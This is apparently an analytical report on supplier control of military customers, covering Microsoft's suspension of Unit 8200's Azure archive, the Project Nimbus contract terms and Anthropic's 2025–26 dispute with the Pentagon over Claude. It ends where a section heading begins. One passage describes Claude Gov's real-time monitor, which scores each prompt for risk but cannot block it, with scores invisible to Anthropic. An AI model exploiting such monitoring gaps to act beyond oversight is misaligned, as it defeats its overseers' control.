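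It is less clear who at Microsoft knew what the unit was storing. The records of the 2021 meeting refer to "sensitive workloads" and do not mention phone calls. According to the records, Nadella suggested that the unit start with certain workloads and gradually move towards the 70 percent. Other documents indicate that engineers expected raw intelligence, including audio files. One source said the purpose was easy to work out when an eavesdropping agency ran out of space for audio.

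Microsoft's spokesperson said that Nadella joined the meeting only for its last ten minutes, that nobody discussed the content of the data, and that the company's work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The records contradict Microsoft's denial that Nadella supported the project, but they do not show that he knew about the phone calls. Headquarters may well have agreed to host an intelligence agency's secret data without asking what it was, although that would have been the easiest time to find out.

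After publication, the Israeli military denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that it supplies the defence ministry with cloud services. Company sources told the Guardian that the denial surprised executives.

Israeli officials had anticipated that they might lose a foreign supplier's services because of a court order, rather than for breaching its terms of service. In 2022 the Justice Ministry warned in an internal legal opinion that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. It noted that the Netherlands, where much of the data was later stored, was preparing a similar law.

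### Why the first review found nothing

Microsoft began its first review after the Guardian and others reported in January 2025 on the Israeli military's growing use of its technology. Company staff and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. In May, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI "to target or harm people in the conflict in Gaza", or that Israel's defense ministry had broken the company's terms. Microsoft did not name the outside firm or release its report.

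Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices, or the parts of the ministry's cloud that other suppliers run. But neither limit explains the mistake, since the recordings were reportedly in Microsoft's own data centres.

A better explanation is that Microsoft relied too heavily on its staff in Israel. The Guardian's *Microsoft investigates Israeli military’s use of Azure cloud storage* (2025) reports that the review depended partly on their assurances. Executives in the United States later found that they could not verify some of this information, and wondered whether certain employees were more loyal to the military than to the company. Several people who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists.

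*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), published by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, a research organisation, concludes that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because "those who knew most told the least". This goes further than the public evidence. The executives had doubts, but nobody has shown that a particular employee lied. Staff with Israeli security clearances may also have been legally unable to tell their American colleagues what they knew.

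Microsoft made a breach harder to find in its first review by asking whether Azure had helped to harm someone in Gaza. To establish that it had, the investigators would have had to follow a transcript into a targeting file, which only the military could do. Mass surveillance is a breach whether or not it leads to a strike, so it takes less evidence to prove. The August article also gave Microsoft a specific unit, type of data and location to check.

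Still, Microsoft already had much of this information in the spring. The Associated Press had reported in February that the Israeli military used Azure to compile information from mass surveillance, including phone calls. Microsoft's files contained subscriptions labelled "8200" and the records of the 2021 meeting. A careful search for surveillance could probably have found the problem before August.

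### What business records can reveal

On 15 August 2025 Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to examine the Guardian's allegations with help from technical consultants. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the review in a memo to staff of 25 September, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. He wrote that the investigators had used the company's own business records, including financial statements, emails and internal messages, and had not opened any of the ministry's files. According to Smith, the records supported "elements of The Guardian's reporting", including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

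Microsoft has not published the investigators' reasoning, but such records could help in several ways. A cloud company charges customers for what they use, so it measures how much each subscription stores and which services it uses. These measurements don't reveal what is in a file, but there are far fewer possible explanations when an eavesdropping agency's account holds thousands of terabytes and runs large amounts of audio through transcription software. Emails and support requests can also show what the customer told Microsoft's engineers. In October 2023, for example, Microsoft received a request marked "Glilot – 8200", after the unit's base, to postpone maintenance because an outage could affect "life-saving systems".

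A broadcaster with a large archive might also store terabytes of audio and transcribe it, and Microsoft would have no reason to object. The records mattered here because of what was known about the customer, and some of that knowledge came from outside the company. Smith thanked the Guardian because its sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments to customers.

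With this method, neither Microsoft nor Covington established exactly what the military had stored or how it used the material in operations, as The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) points out. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. This partly dealt with the missing evidence, but Microsoft did not report any such proof, and its findings stayed the same.

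That seems a reasonable approach for a supplier that will not read its customers' files, because the customer knows what it stored and can explain an innocent use. But an intelligence agency may have to keep quiet even when it has done nothing wrong, so its silence is weak evidence of misuse.

Microsoft could have learned more by opening the files, but other customers also rely on its promise not to, and many have good reasons to keep their data private. A company that searched an account whenever a newspaper made an allegation would create another surveillance problem.

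### What Microsoft switched off

Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled "specified" subscriptions of one unit in the defence ministry, including certain storage and AI services. He did not name the unit. In *Israel/OPT*, Davies and Abraham (2025) reported for the Guardian that it was Unit 8200 and that Microsoft had told Israeli officials the unit had violated its terms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the decision and signed a joint letter asking for the full findings, but complained in May 2026 that Microsoft had still not explained exactly which services it had suspended. The summary Microsoft released in June did not list them either.

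Microsoft could disable particular accounts, a form of technical gating, because the archive depended on servers it controlled. The US rule that requires a federal contractor to keep working during a dispute did not apply here. Disabling accounts was also a much narrower step than ending the contract. Smith stressed that Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue, and the company said in June 2026 that it still supplied the ministry with cloud and AI services, including language translation.

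The cut-off therefore dealt with the mass surveillance but not the downstream use that the Associated Press had described. Other military units with working subscriptions could presumably still translate an intercepted call and pass the text to a targeting system. It is not publicly known whether they do. Microsoft said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence of its technology being used to target people, and it has never withdrawn that finding.

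In *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, Berger (2025) asks where a company should draw the line, and whether Microsoft, if it objects to the surveillance programme itself, should also worry about the unit's use of Word, Excel or Windows. In this case, a practical answer is to withdraw the service that the forbidden use depends on. The unit had turned to Azure because its own servers could not hold the calls, whereas it could have written its reports in almost any word processor. But Microsoft has not published such a rule, so customers can't easily predict what it will do next time.

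Berger sees technology companies as one of the few checks on intelligence agencies, because courts tend to defer to governments on national security. But he warns companies to be extremely careful about cutting off an agency that stores its data with them. If they do it often, governments may stop using foreign suppliers for security work.

Amnesty International noted that Microsoft continued to supply other products for security and military purposes, and asked the company to review all its contracts. A newer dispute concerns Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians have to use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care or family visits. Anadolu Agency's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority in December 2026 to investigate Microsoft's role in the app. They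 cite a whistleblower's internal records, which Amnesty's Security Lab reviewed, as evidence that servers in the Netherlands handle the app's authentication and monitoring. These allegations concern a different system from the call archive. A regulator may be able to demand information that Microsoft does not make public.

### Where the recordings went

The unit apparently moved its data out of the Netherlands soon after the Guardian's article appeared, seven weeks before the cut-off. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to transfer the archive to Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon Web Services. Microsoft mentions only an apparent plan to use "a competing cloud platform", and attributes it to press reports. There is no public confirmation that the recordings reached Amazon, which together with Google runs Israel's government cloud under the Project Nimbus contract.

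Unnamed military officials told Israeli newspapers that Unit 8200 had expected the decision and backed up the data beforehand, and that the cut-off had not damaged the military's operational capabilities. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the long delay makes the claim plausible. If it is true, the surveillance continued without Microsoft.

A faster suspension might have been more effective, but Microsoft would have had to act on a newspaper report before checking it, against a customer that claimed to need the systems to save lives. The article that alerted Microsoft's executives also warned the unit, so Microsoft could not have investigated without the unit's knowledge.

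A US criminal case suggests that the backups may have been incomplete. Mahmoud al-Muhtadi, a Gazan who had moved to Louisiana, is accused of taking part in the October 2023 attack. JNS's *US court records capture Gazan terrorist laughing during Oct. 7 massacre* (2026) describes newly released call transcripts in which the suspect arranges rifles and scarce ammunition during the attack. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, collected 50 recordings from his two phone lines and gave six to the FBI.

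In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported on a court filing in which a Shin Bet representative told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to reach the original recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the cloud services that held them. Al-Muhtadi has asked the court to halt authentication of the six copies. At the time of the report, the court had not ruled, and nobody had shown that the originals were gone or the copies unusable.

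The filing is hard to reconcile with the claim that the military had backed everything up, though the backups may not have included every agency's files. The restrictions may also have unintentionally disrupted a criminal trial, since evidence for it seems to have been stored in the same place as the services Microsoft disabled. If the report is accurate, the Shin Bet has also confirmed in writing that intercepted calls were in Microsoft's cloud, which the military denied in August 2025. The filing does not show whether these calls came from mass surveillance or from monitoring a known suspect.

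### Departures and reforms

In May 2026 Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, stepped down after four years. The Israeli newspaper Globes, as summarised by The Decoder, linked his departure to an internal investigation into whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the defence ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. Several managers in its governance division reportedly left as well, and Microsoft France temporarily took over running the subsidiary. Microsoft was also worried about legal risks in Europe, where some of the servers were. Its June summary does not mention the departures, so the public cannot tell whether Microsoft found misconduct by any individual.

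In that summary Microsoft announced work in five areas:

- a stricter review of national-security contracts before signing
- closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States
- periodic reviews of its use policies and how they apply as projects or political conditions change
- better guidance for employees on acceptable use and when to raise a question
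- a new channel, called Trusted Technology Review, through which employees can report concerns anonymously

The contract review could have helped in 2021, when Unit 8200 was asking for a separate area for secret data and Microsoft could still have insisted on knowing what the area was for. The periodic reviews address scope drift most directly, because a use can change long after both sides have signed. Closer oversight of clearances may help if local secrecy duties kept information from headquarters, though Microsoft also promised to keep obeying each country's clearance laws. An employee bound by those laws might be unable to report the most important information through the anonymous channel.

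None of the five measures lets Microsoft see more of what a customer does. The company announced no outside audits of military accounts and did not say that customers would have to declare what they store. It will still depend on its employees to notice and report forbidden uses. Some employees had already tried to raise concerns publicly. In October 2024 Microsoft fired two workers who had helped organise an unauthorised vigil for Palestinians at its headquarters. One of them was campaigning for the company to stop selling cloud and AI services to the Israeli military. Microsoft said the dismissals followed internal policy.

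Shareholders have not forced Microsoft to go further. In July 2025, 60 investors with shares worth $80 million asked it to examine how it monitors customers who misuse its AI. That December, according to The National, shareholders voted down a proposal for it to assess how well its human rights checks work.

The Israeli defence ministry reportedly wants to renew its contract at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mainly for simpler products such as desktop software. Its IT units have already moved much of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google. If the contract is renewed on these terms, Microsoft's new checks will cover few of the disputed uses, because those will run on its competitors' servers.

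## Project Nimbus: a contract that limits the supplier

Project Nimbus is the Israeli government's programme for buying cloud computing and AI services from Google and Amazon. In 2021 the two companies won the contract, worth $1.2 billion over an initial seven years. Both publish acceptable use policies similar to Microsoft's. But according to leaked Israeli documents, they agreed not to cut off an Israeli agency even if it broke those policies. If Google or Amazon had cut off services to an Israeli agency, as Microsoft did with Unit 8200 in 2025, they might have been in breach of contract.

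The full contract is secret. The public evidence is a 63-page tender document on an Israeli government website, leaked risk reports and emails from Google, leaked papers from Israel's finance ministry, and the companies' brief statements.

### What the contract covers

Israel's finance ministry leads Nimbus, which began in 2019. *Nimbus Tender*, from Israel's Government Procurement Administration, also lists the Ministry of Defense and the army as partners. When the finance ministry announced the deal, it said Nimbus would serve "the defense establishment and others". Google and Amazon won the contract over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, according to Israel Hayom's *Israel signs $1B deal with Amazon, Google cloud services for public sector* (2021).

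Agencies order from each company's catalogue, which runs from video calls to machine-learning tools. They can also buy other companies' software through a government marketplace on the two clouds. The tender document lists organisations that must buy any cloud services they want from Google or Amazon, unless two government committees grant an exemption. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) found two state-owned arms makers on the list, Rafael Advanced Defense Systems and Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), alongside bodies such as the Bank of Israel.

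Google has repeatedly said that it does not direct the Nimbus work at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Like the word "non-offensive" in Project Maven, this wording could describe either Google's intentions or a limit the customer accepted.

Google's internal reports support one part of the statement. Google's staff wrote that Nimbus would handle unclassified work for the defence ministry and the Shin Bet, while a separate contract, code-named Natrolite, would cover classified work. Google did not answer when The Intercept asked about its role in Natrolite. But unclassified data, such as a photograph that a soldier takes at a checkpoint, can be useful to an army.

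Google also expected the defence ministry to be its largest Nimbus customer. The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* cites an internal forecast of $525 million in revenue from the ministry between 2021 and 2028, and $208 million from the rest of the central government. The ministry would account for about 42 percent of the $1.26 billion Google expected in total, which also included revenue from local governments and health care providers.

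### What Google knew before it signed

In December 2020 a Google lawyer, Edward du Boulay, told executives that if the company won the Nimbus bid, it would have to accept "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* quotes his email. He warned that Israel could change the contract unilaterally and that Google would have almost no ability to sue for damages over breaches of the permitted uses.

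A month later, Google's staff set out the risks in a confidential report, which The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* describes. They expected "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the services. Google could not restrict what the defence ministry or the Shin Bet moved to its cloud, and customers could use the services "for any reason except violation of applicable law to the Customer". The staff warned that this could link Google to human rights violations, including in the West Bank.

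Google had hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a human rights consultancy, to assess the deal. BSR recommended that Google withhold AI and machine-learning tools from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers, as it had done in other countries. It also advised Google to check that customers used the services as intended and to write its AI principles into the contract. Israel would then have promised not to use Nimbus for weapons or surveillance.

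Withholding the tools was the most practical of these suggestions, because it would have worked even if Google could not see what its customers were doing. But Google did not follow the advice, and Israel did not accept the AI principles. The Intercept reported in 2022 that the defence ministry had access to Google Cloud's full range of AI tools.

By then it was probably too late to withhold them, since the contract let customers use anything in the catalogue. Google's best opportunity was before it bid, when the head of its cloud business, Thomas Kurian, had to approve the risks personally. Google had a strong commercial reason to go ahead, because it estimated that a data centre in Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, including sales to banks and private companies.

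### How the contract overrides the suppliers' policies

The tender document replaces the companies' standard terms with "Adjusted Terms of Service", which are "the only terms that shall apply" to the cloud services. Israel's finance ministry has refused to release these terms because they are confidential. In October 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on leaked ministry papers, including what they described as a finalised version of the contract. According to their investigation, an Israeli official wrote in a memo that the companies had agreed to "subordinate" their own terms to the contract.

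The finance ministry's analysis lists only three limits on use: agencies may not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the companies' technology. Otherwise they can use any service and store any data they wish. This is close to the "any lawful use" standard and has the same weakness, because the customer is a government that can change its own laws. Israeli courts also have exclusive jurisdiction over the contract, so surveillance that a European court considers illegal could still be permitted.

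Google's staff described another disadvantage in a second report, written after the company won the contract. If Google's terms conflicted with the government's requirements, which the staff called "extensive and often ambiguous", the reading best for the customer would prevail. An unclear ban on surveillance would therefore have been of little use to Google even if it had survived the negotiations.

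According to the leaked papers, the companies also may not suspend service, even if their policies change or Israel violates their terms. Doing so would bring legal action and heavy financial penalties. Israeli officials had anticipated pressure from employees and shareholders, and wanted to prevent a supplier from deciding "that a certain customer is causing them damage". Google had let its Maven contract expire after staff protests. Israel can extend the Nimbus contract to as long as 23 years, and Google's staff saw only a "limited ability for Google to walk away".

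Google must also tell Israel as early as possible when foreign courts or police request Israel's data, and must "Reject, Appeal, and Resist" those requests. Sometimes a court orders a cloud company to hand over data and forbids it to tell the customer. In these cases, the leaked contract reportedly requires the company to signal which country received the data by paying Israel an amount based on that country's telephone dialling code. A company that gave data to the United States (+1) would pay 1,000 shekels within 24 hours, and one that gave data to Italy (+39) would pay 3,900. If even signalling the country was too risky, the company would pay 100,000 shekels.

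Israeli officials acknowledged in the documents that their demands "might collide" with US law. Google said it was "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations, and Amazon said it had no processes for circumventing confidentiality orders. The finance ministry called the insinuation that it compels companies to break the law "baseless". Neither company answered when reporters asked whether it had ever used the code.

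### Can Google suspend a customer?

The New York Times' account conflicts with the leaked Israeli papers on this point. The newspaper reported, based on Google's own documents, that Israel had acknowledged Google's right to suspend customers who violated its terms of service and acceptable use policy. The policy forbids customers from breaking the law, undermining other people's legal rights or spreading computer viruses.

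Israeli officials have described the contract differently. Shortly after Google won it, reporters asked a finance ministry lawyer whether the company could ever end its service to the government, and he replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer who reviewed parts of the leaked Google papers, also concluded that the company had limited ability to monitor or interrupt its services, according to the Asser Institute's *[Interview] Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel*.

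The ministry's lawyer may have meant only that Google could not end the whole contract but could still suspend a single agency, though the leaked papers show that Israel wanted to protect individual customers too. The accounts are easier to reconcile if Google's right to suspend covers only violations of the adjusted terms. Google could then suspend an office that spread viruses, but not one that stored intercepted phone calls. Google's staff seem to have understood the acceptable use policy this narrowly. They saw a "relatively low risk" that Israel would violate it, because a government "should not be posting harmful content itself".

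Google disputes the 2025 reporting. *Google calls allegations of 'secret code' in international cloud services deal 'absurd'* (Android Authority, 2025) quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that "an RFP does not reflect a final contract". An RFP, or request for proposals, is the document a buyer uses to invite bids. The objection to relying on the RFP is reasonable, but the journalists say they also had the finalised contract. Google would not tell them which of Israel's demands it had accepted.

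Google maintains that its terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus. In 2024 its spokesperson repeated this claim and linked to the public versions of both, and its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, told employees that everything on Google's public cloud was subject to them. The finance ministry says Google and Amazon are "bound by stringent contractual obligations that safeguard Israel's vital interests". Amazon does not discuss the terms.

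On the current evidence, Google can probably suspend a customer in some cases, but not for the kinds of military use its critics worry about. Publishing the adjusted terms would mostly settle the question.

### Use by the military and arms makers

In 2024 Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the army's central computing unit, publicly confirmed that the army was using civilian companies' cloud and AI services in the war in Gaza. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the logos of Amazon, Google and Microsoft appeared on her slides. Dembinsky also described a "weapons platform" with an application for marking bombing targets, but this platform ran on the army's internal servers. Her talk is good evidence that the companies' services helped the army in the war, but not that targeting software ran on Nimbus.

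The defence ministry has its own "landing zone" in Google Cloud, a secure entry point through which it can store data and use AI services. TIME saw a draft contract from March 2024 under which Google would help the ministry give "multiple units" access to automation tools. The draft does not specify what the units wanted to automate.

More is known about purchases from Amazon. The Intercept's *As Israel Bombed Gaza, Amazon Did Business With Its Bomb-Makers* (2025) cites internal financial records and emails that show sales to Rafael and IAI in 2024 and 2025. The defence ministry bought Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, for uses including an open-source intelligence project of the army's Central Command. Amazon had already shown it was willing to restrict Rekognition by type of customer when it announced a one-year moratorium on police use in 2020.

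Rafael also bought access to AI models through Bedrock, an Amazon service that offers models from several developers, because it wanted to test Amazon's Titan and Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's usage policy forbids customers to use its models to design weapons, which is Rafael's main business. The records do not show what Rafael did with the models, and it may have used them only for office work. Anthropic said that all users must comply with its policies, but did not answer questions about Rafael.

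Anthropic's policy may not have been enforceable against Rafael in any case. A Nimbus document on the marketplace for other companies' software rules out restrictions of any kind, including "permitted use" rules. Whether this applies to Bedrock is unclear. If it does, Israel's contract with Amazon could override Anthropic's policy even though Anthropic never signed the contract.

### New evidence in 2026

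The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (February 2026) described a former Google employee's complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the complaint, someone with an Israeli army email address asked Google for help in July 2024 because its Gemini model sometimes failed to recognise drones, armoured vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The sender's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli company that the whistleblower describes as an army contractor. Google's support staff offered suggestions and ran tests.

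This was much the same task as Google's work on Maven, and Google's principles against weapons and certain surveillance were still in force. Google replied that it had given only standard help-desk information and that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use. That is not entirely convincing. The Post found that a Google video-analysis service costs 15 cents a minute after the first 1,000 minutes, so $200 would pay for another 22 hours of footage. Gemini may be priced differently, but 22 hours would be enough for a useful test. The whistleblower offered no specific evidence for the claim that the footage related to Gaza, and it is not publicly known whether the account belonged to Nimbus.

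A larger case emerged on 16 November. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarises a Guardian investigation based on leaked documents and military sources. In early 2024 an army department called Rolling Stone reportedly uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv for analysis with Rekognition. The army used the service to look for hostages and people it suspected of terrorism. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* adds that soldiers photographed displaced people at checkpoints, and that the army compared the pictures with its databases to flag suspected militants. The army told The Jerusalem Post that it would not discuss its operational contracts.

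According to the Guardian's documents, the department told Amazon in advance that it intended to use Rekognition for face recognition. Amazon said it had no "visibility" into what customers run in its cloud, but if the documents are accurate, it knew the purpose without inspecting any photographs. Under the leaked terms, it still could not have refused unless the project broke Israeli law.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) complained in 2026 that neither Amazon nor Google had taken meaningful action over Nimbus. Amazon had ignored the EFF's letters, and Google had promised answers but never provided them. The EFF acknowledged that conclusive public evidence of misuse had not emerged for all the companies, but argued that they should act on credible risks instead of waiting for proof.

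### Nimbus and Microsoft's contract compared

Microsoft is the nearest available comparison because it sold similar services to the same defence ministry under separate contracts. Those contracts are not public either, and most of what is known about them comes from Microsoft's statements and from what it did in 2025.

| Term | Google and Amazon (Nimbus) | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Use policy | Adjusted terms, which rank above the companies' own | Standard acceptable use policy and AI code of conduct |
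| Forbidden uses | Breaking Israeli law, infringing copyright, reselling the technology | Include mass surveillance of civilians and inflicting harm |
| Data the customer may store | Any | No general rule known, but an archive from mass surveillance is a breach |
| Suspension for misuse | Prohibited, according to leaked Israeli papers; allowed for policy violations, according to The New York Times | Microsoft disabled some of one unit's services |
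| Penalty for suspending | Legal action and heavy financial penalties | Unknown |
| Length | Seven years at first, which Israel can extend to as long as 23 | Three years for the one contract whose length is known |

The suppliers probably differ less in what they can observe. They all charge for usage, so they keep records of what each customer buys. Microsoft's investigators relied on such business records, and Amazon's leaked records list the customer, the product and sometimes the project. Google may have a further problem, because it agreed to set up a team of Israeli employees with security clearances who would receive information they could not share with the rest of the company. Microsoft had similar difficulties with its own Israeli staff.

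Israel's defence ministry was willing to buy cloud services from Microsoft even though the company kept its standard use policy. Accepting the Nimbus terms was therefore a condition of winning one very large contract, not of doing any business with the Israeli military. Microsoft's position may have hurt its bid for that contract, since Google and Amazon reportedly won partly because they were willing to accept the conditions.

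The contracts may not explain why only Microsoft cut off a customer. Microsoft acted after journalists identified a particular unit, archive and location. Much of the data was in the Netherlands, where the company worried about European law, whereas the photographs sent to Amazon were in Israel. Microsoft's contracts may also contain penalties that it accepted or managed to avoid. Neither Google nor Amazon is known to have tried to suspend service to an Israeli agency, so it is unclear whether the contract stopped them or they did not want to act. The leaked clauses do not appear to prevent them from reviewing their own billing records, as Microsoft did.

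Nimbus also weakened Microsoft's ability to enforce its policy. When Microsoft disabled Unit 8200's services, the unit reportedly planned to move its recordings to Amazon. Under the leaked terms, storing them there would not breach the contract.

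## Claude at the Pentagon: two prohibited uses and the demand for "any lawful use"

According to leaked papers, Israel required Google and Amazon to give up their use policies when they took on the Nimbus cloud contract. The Pentagon made a similar demand of Anthropic in autumn 2025, about a year after US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude. Anthropic accepted most of it but insisted on prohibiting two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued in two courts, and by the end of September it had won in one and lost in the other.

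This dispute is better documented than Google's work on Maven or the Nimbus contract because the lawsuits made public emails, memos and declarations that normally stay private. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin ruled for Anthropic, but neither side disputed most of the facts she set out.

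### Two routes to the user

Claude reached the Pentagon mainly inside other companies' products. Agencies first used it in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir, according to Lin's earlier decision, the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, on partners' platforms. Anthropic only supplied the model. Other defence contractors also built Claude into products they sold to the government.

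In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a direct two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to integrate AI across the department. A month later Anthropic and GSA announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

On the older route, the partner agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. A Pentagon memo likewise refers to the terms of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". If an officer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic might therefore have had to complain to a partner that depended on the Pentagon for business. Lin quoted no use terms from the direct agreement, but she found that the Pentagon's version of the policy had always contained both bans.

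### How the terms loosened

Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity as it happens, and makes users agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov's real-time safeguards are weaker. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

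Anthropic also relaxed the policy itself. By January 2026, according to Lin, the version for the Pentagon's partners allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and do certain kinds of intelligence collection. Lin did not date each change. These permissions were amendments, because Anthropic itself decided to allow more than it allowed ordinary customers.

The Pentagon wanted the rest of the restrictions removed too. In autumn 2025 it and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon said that it, its contractors and their subcontractors must be able to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions, but not the two bans.

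Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On autonomous warfare, he said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task in which mistakes could be so grave. Better models could remove the objection to autonomous warfare, but they would make the objection to surveillance more pressing.

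Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models, "not second-guessing" military expertise. But Anthropic told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", so the Pentagon had some reason to believe that test results alone would not resolve the dispute.

### Venezuela, Iran and targeting with human approval

Press reports that US forces used Claude in the capture of Nicolás Maduro are hard to check because the court record does not describe what the model did. The record does include a related episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. The Pentagon later cited this as a reason to distrust the company. Anthropic submitted media reports that named the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the Venezuelan one, according to the news site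 Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

Nobody has published the executive's words. Lin could not tell from the record whether the question concerned Claude's ability to do the job, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of a July hearing, reports that a Justice Department lawyer called the details unsuitable for the public record. The lawyer insisted that the executive had asked whether the use was right, and added that the question had also worried the contractor.

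Neither side claims that this use broke Anthropic's terms. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that the terms "clearly permitted" it. Before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection.

There is less evidence about Claude's role in the Iran campaign. Fox News (2026) reports that the US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" there and says that humans make the final decisions. Claude provides the language functions of the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the war, so it probably had some part in preparing strikes. But other parts of Maven detect objects and match weapons to them, so the use of Maven does not by itself show that Claude proposed targets. An officer could have asked Claude to search the combined data for likely targets, which would have made its answer a proposal, but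 neither the military's confirmation nor Lin's findings show whether this happened.

If Claude did propose targets, its use widened from intelligence work to targeting, but this probably broke none of Anthropic's terms as long as a person approved each strike. The policy allowed users to analyse foreign intelligence, and warfare is not autonomous in the ordinary sense when an officer examines a target and orders the attack. Amodei also said publicly in February that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations.

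It is less clear what would happen if human approval became a formality. An officer who has a minute to review each target and approves nearly all of them adds little to the system's target selection. Anthropic might call that autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon could reply that a human had decided. Lin's order quotes no definition that would settle the dispute, and Anthropic would not know how long the officer had spent on each target.

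### The Hegseth memo and the February ultimatum

On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy with a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In it he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. The Pentagon had until then been negotiating with one supplier, Anthropic, about one platform, but an exception for the company would now have gone against Hegseth's order.

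Amodei and Michael nevertheless kept exchanging emails and draft clauses. Lin described the private talks as consistently respectful, though both men complained about press coverage. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if Anthropic didn't meet its needs.

When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. It is hard to reconcile treating Claude as too dangerous to keep with treating it as important enough to compel its supply.

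Amodei wrote in a public statement on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

### The designation and the order to stop

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and similar users. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a company that sewed army uniforms from using Claude for its accounts. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose this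 boycott.

Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The Treasury ended its use of Claude, the personnel office blocked access, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything" with the company. Meanwhile, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

The formal paperwork came after the announcement. Michael completed a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination the next day. Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The department's chief information officer then ordered Claude removed from all department systems within 180 days. Lin dates that order to 5 March, while the D.C. Circuit dates it to 6 March.

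On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had called the company an unacceptable threat to national security.

The announcements also affected Anthropic's private business. More than 100 corporate customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the agreement's $200 million value.

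### What Anthropic could see, alter or switch off

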